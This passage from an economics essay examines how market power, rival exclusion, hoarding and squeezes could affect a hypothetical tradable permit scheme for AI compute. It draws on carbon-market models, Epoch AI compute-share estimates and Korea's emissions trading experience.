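Godal's *Strategic markets in property rights without price-takers* uses this kind of model to simulate carbon trading between countries under the Kyoto Protocol, assuming the United States takes part, though it never ratified the treaty. If every country took the price as given, a permit for a ton of carbon would cost $141. The United States would make 61% of all purchases and Russia 60% of all sales. If the United States alone used its market power, the price would fall to about $85. If Russia did the same, the price would rise again, and giving market power to more countries would change it less.

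The amount of trade, by contrast, kept shrinking as Godal moved countries out of the fringe, and moving a small country sometimes reduced it a lot. Making Australia the twelfth strategic country removed about 87 million tons of permits from the market, more than twice as many as the United States had removed at the start. When only Iceland was left as a price taker, trade almost ceased and the total cost of meeting the targets was about four times the competitive level.

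That result reflects the model's assumptions more than the behaviour of carbon markets. In the model, large traders can respond only to a price that the fringe sets. When the fringe is tiny, any sizeable sale would make the price collapse, so a large seller and a large buyer trade almost nothing even though both would gain from trading. Two real companies in that position would negotiate with each other directly. The model is therefore a reasonable guide if many small developers trade compute permits, but a bad one if the market consists of five frontier laboratories.

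### Markets with no small firms

Montero reviews an alternative model by Malueg and Yates (2009), in which every trader is large. Each firm tells a market maker how many permits it would buy or sell at each price, and the market maker finds the price at which purchases equal sales. Firms understate how much they want to buy or sell, so they trade less than is efficient, but much more than in the model with a vanishing fringe. The outcome approaches efficiency as the number of firms rises.

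If marginal values fall at the same rate for every firm, and each firm can shift its schedule up or down but not change its slope, then *n* firms trade (*n* − 1)/*n* of the competitive amount and lose 1/*n*² of the possible gains from trade. In the first example of a compute market, a large firm and a small one started with 50 permits each and traded 20 at $30. If both hold back in this way, they trade 10, still at $30, and lose a quarter of the gains. Five firms would lose only 4%.

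Those figures are probably too optimistic. The model always produces the competitive price, whoever holds the permits, and Montero suspects this is because it allows firms only one way to misreport. If firms could also choose the slope of their schedules, he expects many possible outcomes, including perfect competition, with no way to tell from theory alone which would occur. Some evidence is more encouraging. In *Market power, private information, and the optimal scale of pollution permit markets*, Yates, Doyle and colleagues (2013) applied their analysis to North Carolina's Neuse River and found that the market's performance was not very sensitive to its structure. In *Bilateral Oligopoly in Pollution Permit Markets*, Schnier, Doyle and colleagues (2014) found that laboratory subjects exploited their market power less than the theory predicts.

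*Strategic trade in pollution permits* (Dickson and MacKenzie, 2016) presents a more pessimistic model. Firms that want to sell put permits into a common pool, and firms that want to buy put in money. The price is the total money divided by the total permits, and each buyer receives permits in proportion to what it paid. No firm is a price taker, and each decides whether to buy or sell by comparing the price it expects with the value to it of one more permit.

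A seller that provides a share σ of all the permits on offer stops selling once the value to it of one more permit has risen to (1 − σ) times the price. A firm providing half the supply, for example, stops when one more permit is worth only half the price to it. A buyer that provides a share σ of all the money offered stops buying when one more permit is worth 1/(1 − σ) times the price to it. Some worthwhile trades therefore never happen unless every firm's share is negligible.

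Trade may not happen at all. Take *n* identical sellers and *m* identical buyers. From Dickson and MacKenzie's conditions it follows that they trade only if the buyers value one more permit at more than

*n*/(*n* − 1) × *m*/(*m* − 1)

times what the sellers do. With two firms on each side, this is a factor of four, so buyers who value a unit of compute at $39 would get nothing from sellers who value it at $10. With five on each side the factor is 1.56. A single seller never trades, because it would collect all the buyers' money however few permits it put in, and the buyers know that. Two companies bargaining directly could avoid this trap, so the exact thresholds matter less than the direction: a thin market can leave large gains unused.

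The price in this model usually differs from the competitive one, which can make some firms switch between buying and selling. If sellers are fewer and stronger than buyers and push the price up, a developer that would have bought a few permits under competition may sell some instead. Dickson and MacKenzie also find that moving from an even allocation to one that favours heavy users shrinks both supply and demand, possibly to nothing. A regulator who allocates compute permits by past use could therefore end up with very little trade. This is harmless if past use matches current needs, but a newcomer has no past use and may find nobody willing to sell.

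A company's power over its own customers also affects the permit price. In the same model, firms that each have a monopoly in their own product produce less and need fewer permits, which lowers the permit price. An AI developer with captive users might demand less compute than one facing competition, and the resulting low permit price would not mean that the permit market itself was competitive.

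All these models predict too little trade when large firms face each other, but their price predictions differ. Low trading volume is therefore a better warning sign than price, though a regulator would still have to judge how much trade there should be.

### Who owns AI compute, and who uses it

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. Epoch AI measures compute by converting each chip into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

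GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* cites an Oxford University report that found that nine companies control about 70% of the market for AI computing hubs. Chinese companies run 39 of these hubs, or about 30%. Their share is much larger by this count than by Epoch's because a count of hubs doesn't measure how powerful each one is.

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. The US authorities' 2023 merger guidelines class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports Epoch's estimates for the other four owners: just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents for Microsoft, about 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta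 and just over 1 million for Oracle. The shares of Google and these four in the world total of 20 million give an index of about 1,240. The remaining owners would add at most about 140 points if none is larger than Oracle.

But the companies that train and run the leading models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented machines as the cloud company's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates how much compute each company uses. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. The ranges are wide, with DeepMind's running from 1 to 2.5 million.

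These five developers used less than half of the compute then in operation, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at roughly 16 million H100-equivalents. The rest went to uses such as smaller developers' models and the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social media. The index therefore depends heavily on what a permit scheme covers:

| Shares measured | Largest firm's share | Top five's share | Index |
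|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of all AI compute | Google, 25% | 71% | about 1,240 to 1,380 |
| Use of all operating AI compute | OpenAI, 11% | 38% | at least 330 |
| Use among the five frontier developers only | OpenAI, 28% | 100% | about 2,220 |

A cap on all AI compute that required whoever used the compute to hold permits would bring in many buyers and sellers besides the frontier laboratories. A cap like Christoph's, which covers only high-stakes training runs, would create a market close to the one shown in the bottom row. That row is only an approximation because it includes compute used to answer users and omits Chinese and smaller developers. Still, a narrow scheme aimed at the most dangerous models is likely to create a much more concentrated permit market than a broad one.

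The shares are also changing fast. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. In an illustration that Epoch calls naive, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their use every year while the total triples, which would give them about 80% within five years. Two firms with 40% each would score at least 3,200 on the index. A binding cap would interrupt this trend, because the two companies could then grow faster than the total only by obtaining permits that others would have used.

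### Why shares of compute are only a rough guide

Hahn's model implies that a firm's share of net trade matters more than its share of chips or computing. These shares can differ widely. In Godal's competitive simulation, Russia produced 12% of the emissions but made 60% of the permit sales, because its allocation far exceeded its needs. The 15 countries then in the EU produced 24% of the emissions but made only 19% of the purchases.

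For compute, the gap would depend first on who must surrender the permits. If developers must, OpenAI would need permits for all the compute it rents, while Google would need none for the machines it rents out. Google owns a quarter of the world's chips, but it says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, so its share of chips would overstate its own demand for permits. If cloud companies must surrender the permits, chip ownership would be the better measure of demand.

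Free allocation also changes which firms have reason to move the price. Suppose a regulator gave out permits in proportion to compute use at the end of 2025. OpenAI would receive the most, but if its needs then grew at the same rate as everyone else's, it would have little reason to trade or to move the price. Anthropic would receive fewer and would have to buy more if it kept growing faster than the others. A developer that had fallen behind could become an important seller. SpaceXAI took a similar step with hardware in 2026, when it agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic.

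In an auction with no free permits, by contrast, a developer's share of compute use roughly measures its buying power, and the two or three largest developers would have the most to gain from bidding low.

### A less concentrated industry

Plan A aims to spread advanced AI across many companies and countries, though the recent growth of OpenAI and Anthropic points toward concentration. If the plan succeeded, sellers would have less power over the permit price. In the example with 60 unused permits, twenty equal holders would leave fewer than three idle in total and charge less than $6.

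Montero points out that government intervention can make a country act as one large trader even when its permits belong to hundreds of small firms. A tax on permit exports restricts supply to the rest of the world and raises the price there, while a subsidy for cleaner technology reduces the country's demand for permits and lowers the price. If companies under Plan A could trade permits across borders, the United States or China could tax permit exports to raise the price abroad, however many developers it had.

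## When would a firm buy permits to hold back its rivals?

A firm would buy extra permits to hold back other permit users if it competes with them for customers and gains more from weakening them than the permits cost. The dominant firm in Hahn's model has no such motive. But AI developers sell similar services to many of the same customers, so a developer that is short of compute may lose business to one that isn't.

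Salop and Scheffman (1983) described the general strategy, which they called raising rivals' costs. Misiolek and Elder (1989), in *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights*, applied it to permits. In their model, as in Hahn's, a dominant firm and a fringe of small firms trade permits, but the firms also compete to sell a product. When the dominant firm buys permits, it drives up their price, which raises the fringe's costs and reduces its output. The dominant firm can then sell more of the product or charge more for it. So it buys more permits, or sells fewer, than Hahn's firm would.

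### Adding rivalry to the worked example

In the earlier example with a cap of 90 units, a large firm with *e* free permits ended up with *x* = 36 + 0.4*e*. Suppose it also gains *d* dollars for every permit the fringe has to do without. Adding *d* to the firm's marginal value of compute, 120 − *x*, changes its condition to

120 − *x* + *d* = (2*x* − 60) + 2(*x* − *e*),

which gives

*x* = 36 + 0.4*e* + 0.2*d*.

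Each additional $5 of *d* leads the firm to hold one more permit.

| Free permits to large firm | *d* | Large firm ends with | Fringe ends with | Price | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $0 | 60 | 30 | $60 | $0 |
| 60 | $50 | 70 | 20 | $80 | $150 |
| 90 | $50 | 82 | 8 | $104 | $726 |
| 0 | $50 | 46 | 44 | $32 | $294 |
| 0 | $120 | 60 | 30 | $60 | $0 |

An allocation of 60 was efficient when the firm cared only about the permit market. With *d* at $50, the firm buys 10 more permits for $800, although the computing they allow is worth only $550 to it. It accepts the $250 loss because its rivals' shortage brings it $500. The regulator would now have to start the firm with only 35 permits to get an efficient result, and would need to know *d* to calculate that number.

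A firm that starts with no permits wants a low permit price as a buyer but a high one as a competitor. At a *d* of $120 these motives cancel out and the firm holds the efficient 60. Misiolek and Elder likewise found that exclusion can add to Hahn's loss or reduce it, depending on the initial allocation. But small firms are worse off than if the large buyer cared only about its own permit bill. They end up with 30 units instead of 54, and a newcomer pays $60 per permit instead of $12.

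These totals leave out customers, so a zero in the last column does not mean that customers are unharmed. The cap fixes total compute at 90, so if the large firm uses all its permits and is as good as the fringe at turning compute into services, customers may get as much service as before. But they will have fewer suppliers to choose from, and the gain *d* may be money that they pay in higher prices.

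A regulator would find this behaviour hard to detect from trading records. In Montero's example, a large firm and a fringe have identical costs and receive equal numbers of permits, and the large firm has market power over both permits and the product. The large firm trades no permits, just as it would under perfect competition. It wants to keep permits from its rivals, but it also needs fewer permits itself because it cuts output to raise the product price, and the two effects cancel out. By his equations, the firm keeps permits worth about 1.43 to it that it could sell for about 2.11. Montero concedes that the exact cancellation depends partly on his numbers, but he doubts that a large firm's purchases reveal much about its motives.

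In laboratory experiments reported in *The Effect of Market Power in Emission Permit Markets*, Godby (1997) found that dominant firms repeatedly used permits to shut rivals out of product markets.

### When it pays to buy every permit

The most extreme way to exclude a rival is to buy all the permits. *Tradable Emission Rights and Strategic Interaction* (von der Fehr, 1993) gives the conditions under which this is profitable. It models two identical firms that divide a fixed number of permits between them and then each choose how much to sell. Their combined profit is highest when one firm holds all the permits, provided that their products are interchangeable, one firm can produce the combined output at no greater cost than two, and a firm without permits cannot operate at a profit. One firm can then pay the other more for its permits than the other would earn by using them, and both gain.

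An ordinary merger would also end competition between the two firms, but new entrants could still come in afterwards. A firm that holds every permit can keep new entrants out as well.

In von der Fehr's numerical example, a firm can produce more from the same permits by installing cleaner equipment, and a given improvement costs the same however much the firm produces. Software that gets more answers out of each FLOP has similar costs, since a developer can write it once and use it for every customer. At the equipment cost he uses, his formulas imply that moving from an even split to a monopoly raises combined profits by 42% and lowers consumer surplus, the difference between what customers are willing to pay and what they do pay, by 29%. The total of profits and consumer surplus rises by about 7%, because the monopolist needs less equipment. If equipment were much cheaper, the total would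 be higher under the even split.

Buying out a rival is less attractive when customers see the two products as different, or when costs rise steeply as a firm grows. In either case, two firms can earn more in total than one, so neither has a reason to sell.

Buying permits to hold back rivals is also harder if firms outside the industry use the same permits. Von der Fehr's main example of a vulnerable industry was British electricity, where two private companies produced most of the country's sulphur dioxide. Those two competitors would have largely made up a national permit market, but a Europe-wide market would probably have removed the problem. The same reasoning favours a broad compute cap, because a developer trying to corner the permits would have to outbid companies running advertising systems and many other users. A cap on frontier training runs alone would offer much less protection.

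Even a firm that can't buy every permit may buy more than it needs. Von der Fehr found two reasons to do so when firms compete by choosing how much to sell. Extra permits raise the rival's costs, as in Misiolek and Elder's model. They also lower the firm's own cost of serving one more customer, so the rival cuts back because it expects the firm to expand. This second effect also increases output, which is good for customers, but the threat of expansion is credible only if the firm can't easily resell the permits.

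If firms compete on price instead, low costs can provoke a price war. This gives a firm a reason to hold fewer permits, so the overall effect is uncertain. Quantity competition probably describes AI under a tight cap better, because permits would limit how many customers each developer could serve.

Von der Fehr also found that a firm may spend too little on cutting pollution, because a firm that needs more permits competes harder for them. That would work against the aim of Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, which is to reward energy efficiency. However, the result can reverse if the investment also makes production much cheaper, as more efficient AI software often does.

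### When the excluded rival is less efficient

Excluding a rival can raise total welfare if the firm that does it has lower production costs. In a hypothetical market, the price is $100 minus the number of units sold. The leader can produce a unit for $10 and its rival for $40. Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking the other's sales as given. This example leaves out payments for permits.

| | Both firms operate | Leader excludes rival |
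|---|---|---|
| Leader's output | 40 | 45 |
| Rival's output | 10 | 0 |
| Price | $50 | $55 |
| Leader's profit | $1,600 | $2,025 |
| Rival's profit | $100 | $0 |
| Consumer surplus | $1,250 | $1,012.50 |
| Total | $2,950 | $3,037.50 |

Without its rival, the leader sells less than the two firms sold together and charges more. Customers lose $237.50, but total value rises by $87.50 because 10 units no longer cost $40 each to make. If the rival could also produce for $10, total value with both firms in the market would be $3,600, and excluding the rival would reduce it by $562.50.

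A regulator therefore needs to know each firm's costs to say whether exclusion reduces efficiency, though it can see without them that access has got worse. These totals also describe a single period, so they leave out the possibility that a newcomer with high costs today would have become the cheaper producer after a few years of practice.

### Paying to keep a newcomer out

The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that a monopolist may outspend a newcomer to secure a patent, even if the newcomer is better at research. The same logic applies to a block of permits that an entrant needs.

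Suppose the incumbent earns $100 a year as a monopolist. If an entrant gets a block of permits, the two will earn $40 each. The entrant will pay up to $40 for the block. The incumbent will pay up to $60, the profit it would lose if the entrant got the block, even if it has no other use for the permits. It can win an auction by bidding just over $40.

Buying permits to keep an entrant out works because a monopolist earns more than two competitors combined. If the entrant's product were so different that each firm would earn $55 when both competed, the incumbent would pay at most $45 to protect its $100 monopoly profit, and the entrant would outbid it.

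Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the argument assumes nobody can resell a patent. If resale is possible, a more efficient entrant always wins the patent race, but the two firms then make a deal that leaves one of them with a monopoly, and it is as likely to be the entrant as the incumbent. Permits are tradable by design, so the objection applies to them too. An entrant that bought the block for $40 could sell it to the incumbent for $50, and both would be better off than if they competed. Resale can leave production to the better producer, but customers still have only one supplier unless competition law blocks the deal.

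Another objection is that pre-emption is less likely when the outcome depends on luck. *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, Reinganum's (1984) reply to Gilbert and Newbery, shows that when research may or may not succeed, the incumbent wins the patent less than half the time, because a monopolist has less to gain from an invention that would partly replace its existing profits. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* makes the related point that in a race without luck, even a tiny lead deters a rival. The highest bidder in a permit auction is certain to get the permits, so pre-emption is more plausible there than in research. But it is still uncertain what the entrant could have achieved with the permits, so an incumbent might pay $41 a year to stop a project that would have failed.

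### Ways round a blockade

Buying up permits will not hold back rivals that can manage without them. Bornstein and Bedi give the example of DeepSeek, which economised when chips were scarce, partly by using software that activates only some of a model's parts for each task and compresses the information it keeps in memory. A developer that bought up permits might similarly push its rivals to become more efficient. But DeepSeek still needed a great deal of compute, and rivals can economise only so far.

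A rival might also move abroad, as Bornstein and Bedi fear, and would have more reason to if it could not get permits at all. A regulator could make moving less useful by requiring permits for all computing that serves domestic customers, wherever the machines are. But a company could still train a model abroad and buy permits only for the computing needed to answer domestic users.

A buyer's power to raise the permit price also depends on the penalty for missing permits. *Game theory analysis for carbon auction market through electricity market coupling* (Bossy, Maïzi and Pourtallier, 2018) models a carbon auction in which producers pay a fixed amount for each unit of emissions they can't cover. If a compute scheme let firms pay $75 per unit instead of surrendering permits, no buyer could push the permit price above $75. But total computing could then exceed the cap, which would be unacceptable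 in a scheme meant to limit dangerous training runs.

If the regulator issues new permits every year, the incumbent has to outbid the entrant every year, unless it can save the permits it bought earlier. It may also face more than one entrant. Suppose two blocks are for sale, each enough for one newcomer, and three competing firms would earn $25 each. Keeping both newcomers out costs just over $80 and leaves the incumbent with less than $20, so it would do better to let them in and earn $25.

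When there are several incumbents, each may wait for another to pay. Suppose two firms earn $40 each, and a third firm's entry would leave all three earning $25. The entrant will pay up to $25 for its permits. Its entry would cost each incumbent only $15, so neither will outbid it alone. Together they would lose $30, so they would gain by sharing the cost of keeping it out. Sharing the cost requires either an agreement, which competition law would normally forbid, or an unspoken habit of taking turns.

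A firm is therefore most likely to buy permits to exclude rivals when it is well ahead of them, the cap is narrow and international, and permits last a long time. Plan A has some of these features, since its building permits cover a chip for life and its participating countries all limit compute. But it also aims to have many developers, which would make it harder for any one of them to pay to exclude rivals and keep the benefit for itself.

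### Does a race for AI leadership make exclusion more attractive?

Bornstein and Bedi describe companies investing heavily in a race for AI dominance, but their model contains no rivalry, so *d* is zero.

If the leader wins a large prize, *d* could be high. Suppose leadership is worth $10,000 to the large firm in the worked example, and each permit the fringe lacks raises the large firm's chance of leading by half a percentage point. Then *d* is $50, as in the table's second row. If leadership is worth $30,000, *d* is $150, and a firm that starts with 60 permits buys the other 30, leaving the fringe with none. Bossy and colleagues assume that electricity producers pursue market share instead of profit, and note that such firms may buy permits just to keep others from having them, so their model limits each producer's purchases.

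However, the prize gives a firm a reason to take permits from a rival only if doing so changes who wins. A university or a start-up that builds on other companies' models has almost no chance of leading the race, so a frontier developer gains little by depriving it of compute. The rivals worth holding back are the other frontier developers, though holding one back also benefits every other competitor, at no expense to them. Because frontier developers all need permits and can afford to bid for them, a race could lead to expensive bidding among the largest firms, and small users would pay the resulting high price even though nobody was trying to exclude them.

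Recent behaviour gives mixed evidence about the size of *d*. SpaceXAI rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor, which suggests that it valued the rent more than keeping Anthropic short of compute. But without a cap, Anthropic could have looked for machines elsewhere, so refusing might have achieved little. Refusing to sell permits would hurt a rival more when the number of permits is fixed.

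The United States is a clearer example of an actor willing to pay to keep compute from a rival. It restricted chip exports to slow China's development of AI, and the rules cost American chipmakers sales. A government with that aim might buy permits in an international market and leave them unused, or pay its own companies to do so. The value of *d* may therefore be higher between countries than between companies.

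### Would a tax be better?

Von der Fehr argued that a charge on emissions avoids these strategies. But a regulator needs good information about costs to set a charge that achieves a particular emissions total.

Mansur (2007), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, was more favourable to permits, concluding that they can soften the effect of a firm's market power over its product. Such a firm restricts output to raise the product's price. If it pollutes more per unit than its competitors, the cutback reduces demand for permits and their price falls. This lowers the firm's own costs, so it cuts output by less than it would under a fixed tax.

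If the firm is cleaner than its competitors, cutting its output shifts production to dirtier firms and pushes up the permit price. This raises the competitors' costs by more than the firm's own. Permits still do better than a tax in this case, but only if the permit price does not respond too strongly to further changes in the firm's output.

Mansur simulated the wholesale electricity market of Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland in 1999, where the firms with market power were relatively dirty. Their behaviour cut the region's nitrogen oxide emissions by about 9% and the permit price by 48%, compared with simulated perfect competition. The loss from imperfect competition would have been about 7% greater under a tax than under permits.

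For compute, a "dirty" firm would use more permits than its competitors to provide the same service. Suppose a large developer runs bigger models than its rivals and limits access to them to keep its prices high. It then needs fewer permits, which lowers the permit price and encourages it to serve more customers. A developer with unusually efficient models might instead raise the permit price.

Mansur's result does not resolve von der Fehr's concern, because his simulated firms take the permit price as given and cannot enter or leave the market, so they cannot use permits to exclude rivals. Mansur's argument is most relevant to a broad compute cap, under which even a large developer would have little power over the permit price. But the price would also respond less to the developer's output, so permits would have only a small advantage over a tax. Exclusion would be a greater danger under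 a narrow cap on frontier training, because the main permit buyers would compete in the same product market. A tax would remove that danger but limit compute less certainly.

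## When does saving permits for later become hoarding?

Saving becomes hoarding when a firm keeps permits beyond its present and expected needs to move the price or hurt rivals. Most firms with unused permits have a more ordinary reason. South Korean cement makers have spare carbon permits because a construction slump has cut their output. One of them, Asia Cement, plans to carry over as many as it can as insurance in case production recovers, according to Lee's 2026 news report, *생산 줄어든 시멘트업계, 탄소배출권 적극 처분*. Asia Business Daily's *Carbon Emission Permits Surge 2.5 Times in Six Months* reported that other Korean companies put off selling in 2026, betting that the price would go on rising. A firm can make that bet even if it is too small to influence the price.

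A large firm could save permits to create a shortage, and a register of holdings would look the same as if the firm had saved that number as insurance or as a bet. A ban on saving would stop that firm, but it would also stop firms from saving for the other two reasons, which can both be useful.

### How firms save when none can move the price

A saved permit earns no interest, so a firm interested only in profit will keep one if it expects the price to rise by at least as much as it could earn by selling the permit and investing the cash. Suppose a permit costs $60 and the interest rate is 10%. If firms expect a price of $70 next year, they buy permits now to save them, which pushes up today's price. If they expect $62, they sell their saved permits, and today's price falls. They stop when next year's expected price is 10% above today's. So while price takers are saving permits, the price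 rises at the rate of interest. Economists call this Hotelling's rule, which Harold Hotelling derived in 1931 for exhaustible resources such as oil.

Firms save when they expect permits to become scarcer, usually because the cap will tighten. Montero works through a case in which firms receive a one-off stock of permits on top of a fixed yearly issue. With interest at 10%, the price starts at 45% of its long-run level and reaches that level after eight years, by which time firms have used up the stock. After that, they use each year's permits in the year they receive them.

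This kind of saving moves permits from years when they are plentiful to years when they are scarce, so it is efficient for the same reason that trade between firms is. A large stock of unused permits is therefore not proof of hoarding. Liski and Montero (2008) report in *Market Power in an Exhaustible Resource Market* that American power companies saved almost a third of the 38.1 million sulphur permits they received for 1995 to 1999, because they knew that the limits would tighten in 2000.

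### What a large holder does with its stock

Liski and Montero modelled a market for pollution permits with one large firm and a fringe of small ones. The firms divide a one-off stock of permits and then receive a smaller fixed number every year. At the start of each year, everyone can see how many saved permits the large firm and the fringe hold. The large firm announces how many it will sell or buy. The small firms then decide how many to use and how many to save, based on what they expect the large firm to do later, and the price settles where supply meets demand. The large firm can't bind itself to a plan, so the small firms believe only plans that it will still want to follow when the time comes.

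If the large firm's stock is bigger than the amount it would use itself in a competitive market, the firm sells permits, but too slowly. Each year it stops selling where Hahn's dominant seller would, when one more sale would add no more revenue than the permit is worth to the firm for its own use. The revenue from one more sale and the value of using the permit must also both rise at the rate of interest, because otherwise the firm would gain by moving sales between years.

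When one large firm and a group of small firms hold saved permits, the price starts above the competitive level. It rises at the rate of interest while the small firms still have saved permits, because they would sell if it rose more slowly and buy more if it rose faster. Once they run out, only the large firm is still saving, and the price rises more slowly than the rate of interest. Small firms would not save permits for that return, but the large firm does because selling faster would lower the price of all the permits it sells. The saved permits last longer than they would under competition.

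A regulator could watch for times when one firm holds nearly all the saved permits and everyone expects the permit price to rise more slowly than the interest rate. A price taker in that firm's position would sell, unless it wanted to keep the permits as insurance. Holding them under these conditions is therefore better evidence of hoarding than the size of the stock.

In Montero's example, giving the whole stock to the large firm raises the starting price by 55%, makes the stock last 19% longer and adds 28% to the cost of meeting the cap.

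A large firm with too few permits has much less power. In the earlier worked example, a dominant buyer that started with no permits pushed the price down from $60 to $12. Small firms that can save their permits don't have to accept $12, because they know the buyer will need more next year and can wait for a higher price. Liski and Montero prove that, in their model, the price then equals the competitive price. In Montero's later example, the buyer keeps a little power, lowering the starting price by about 4% and raising the cost of meeting the cap by 7%. The buyer is weak because it can't commit to staying out of the market later. If it could trade only once, it would buy 1.44 units of the stock instead of the efficient 2.5, and would do as much harm as a dominant seller under the same limit.

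This changes the advice for regulators. In Hahn's model, a large firm with too few permits is as much of a problem as one with too many. When permits keep their value from year to year, moving permits from the large firm to small ones makes market power less likely, which Liski and Montero see as an argument for auctions. The same result hurts newcomers that have no permits, because they can no longer count on a large buyer to keep permit prices low.

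### Could a firm buy its way to a corner?

A firm that starts with few permits might try to buy enough of them to become the dominant seller later. Liski and Montero show that this loses money in their model. Suppose everyone expects the price to reach $80 next year, once the firm controls the market. With interest at 10%, nobody will sell a permit today for less than about $73. If the firm buys at that price and sells for $80 next year, it at best recovers its money with interest. But each extra permit it sells next year lowers the price of the others, so the last one adds less than $80 to its revenue. The small firms that kept their permits get the higher price without paying to raise it.

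The argument assumes that sellers can see how many permits large holders have. Liski and Montero acknowledge that a dominant seller may earn more than their model allows if large holders can hide their stocks, for instance behind brokers. The model also assumes that the large firm wants permits only to use or sell. A firm that also gains when its rivals run short may hoard permits even at a loss.

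### This year's surplus is a poor guide

Liski and Montero's comparison covers all the years in which firms expect to save permits. They illustrate it with the former Soviet countries under the Kyoto Protocol. If the scheme had covered only 2008 to 2012, those countries would, under competition, have needed about 75% of their permits. By not cutting their own emissions and holding back permits for 18 million tons of carbon a year, they could have almost doubled the price.

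The picture changes if the market continues to 2050 and firms can save permits. In one simulation, allocations later fall by 2% a year, and the region's emissions over the whole period use up all the permits it receives, so it has no surplus to exploit. In another, allocations fall by only 1% a year and poorer countries supply fewer credits, and the region again has too many permits. (When the two economists checked the American sulphur market, they found its largest holders on the buying side.)

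A developer with far more compute permits than chips may likewise be harmless if it is building data centres that will need them. But a firm whose permits match its needs over the whole period can still become a dominant seller in the later years if it has too few permits at first and too many later.

### More permits than chips

Withholding occurs in a version of the market with a cap of 90 units. The large firm holds all 90 permits but has chips for only 50 units, so it has 40 permits to spare. The small firms will buy *q* permits at a price of 120 − 2*q*. Selling all 40 would lower the price to $40 and earn $1,600. The firm earns more by selling 30 at $60, for $1,800, and leaving ten unused, although the small firms would have paid at least $40 for each of those ten. If permits expire at the end of the year, nobody does the computing those ten would have allowed.

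Now suppose the firm can save permits and will have more chips next year. Each saved permit will be worth $44 to it next year, or $40 today at 10% interest. A price taker in the same position would sell all 40 permits now, because the small firms would pay at least $40 for each. The large firm sells only 20, at $80 each, and saves the rest.

| | Small firms get | Price | Large firm keeps | Value lost |
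|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price taker | 40 | $40 | 0 | $0 |
| Dominant seller, permits expire | 30 | $60 | 10, unused | $500 |
| Dominant seller, permits can be saved | 20 | $80 | 20, for next year | $400 |

Letting a firm save permits makes the market more efficient, since the firm will eventually use them. But it worsens access, because small firms have less compute this year and pay more for it.

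If a regulator asked about the 20 saved permits, the firm could truthfully say it needs them for chips on order. But a price taker with the same need would have sold them. To identify hoarding, a regulator therefore has to estimate what the permits will be worth to the firm and compare that with what others would pay now, rather than only ask whether the firm has a use for them.

### A squeeze before the surrender date

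By the end of a compliance year, firms can't undo the computing they have done, so a firm that is short of permits will pay almost any price up to the penalty. In a squeeze, a large holder waits until then and sells only a few permits at a very high price.

Suppose some firms are short of 20 permits in total, while other small firms have 12 to spare and one large firm has 20. If unused permits expire and everyone offers their spare ones, the price falls close to zero because there are more than enough. But the short firms can't all comply without at least eight of the large firm's permits. If the penalty is $180 for each missing permit, the large firm can offer only those eight at slightly under $180 each and earn almost $1,440. The other sellers can charge the same price. A large holder can squeeze the market this way whenever the short firms need more permits than all the other sellers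 have.

Heavy penalties make a squeeze more profitable. In Korea the fine can reach three times the average market price, and in China it is five to ten times the market value of the missing permits, according to *Compare ETS*, the International Carbon Action Partnership's guide to carbon markets. Regulators can't simply lower these penalties because they need high ones to enforce a cap.

A developer with enough cash can protect itself by buying permits as it uses compute. Korea also lets companies borrow some permits from their own future allocations. Borrowing would help an established developer, but a newcomer that receives no free permits would have nothing to borrow against.

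Yoon (2023) reports in *Approaches to enhance the market functionality of the K-ETS*, a Korea Development Institute paper, that some companies in Korea's carbon market complained year after year that they could hardly find permits to buy before the deadline. These are symptoms of a squeeze, but Yoon attributes them to companies that held on to permits to avoid risk, and describes no plot by a large holder. Many cautious firms can leave few permits for sale without intending to, and each shortage gives them another reason to be cautious. In 2018 the government offered 5.5 million permits from its reserve shortly before the deadline, and companies bought 4.7 million.

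A ministry official told Park (2026), in *3만원도 뚫렸다*, that the price still becomes more volatile in the weeks before settlement because companies that must buy and companies that must sell enter the market at the same time.

### What happened when Korea limited saving

Korea restricted saving in April 2017, two years after its market opened. ICAP's *Changes to banking rules in Korean ETS* attributes this to concern that companies were hoarding their free permits. A company could carry 10% of its average yearly allocation plus 20,000 permits into the next phase, and the finance ministry would deduct anything above that from the company's later allocation. By Yoon's account of their motives, most of these companies were insuring themselves rather than hoarding in the strict sense.

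In 2019 the government tied saving to selling. A company could now carry forward a multiple of its net sales, meaning the permits it had sold minus those it had bought. If the multiple is *m*, a company has to sell 1/(*m* + 1) of its surplus to keep the rest. The multiple was three for 2018 permits, so a company had to sell a quarter. It was one for 2020 permits, so a company had to sell half. (There was also a minimum amount that companies could carry whatever they sold.)

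The rule brought permits onto the market. From 2020, companies sold heavily between March, when they learned how much they had emitted, and the surrender date in June. The price fell, whereas a squeeze would have raised it. In late 2019 and early 2020, Korean permits had been among the most expensive in the world. They then lost two-thirds of their value while prices in the other main markets doubled or tripled, even though Korea had also set itself tougher climate targets. The government imposed temporary price floors in 2021 and 2023.

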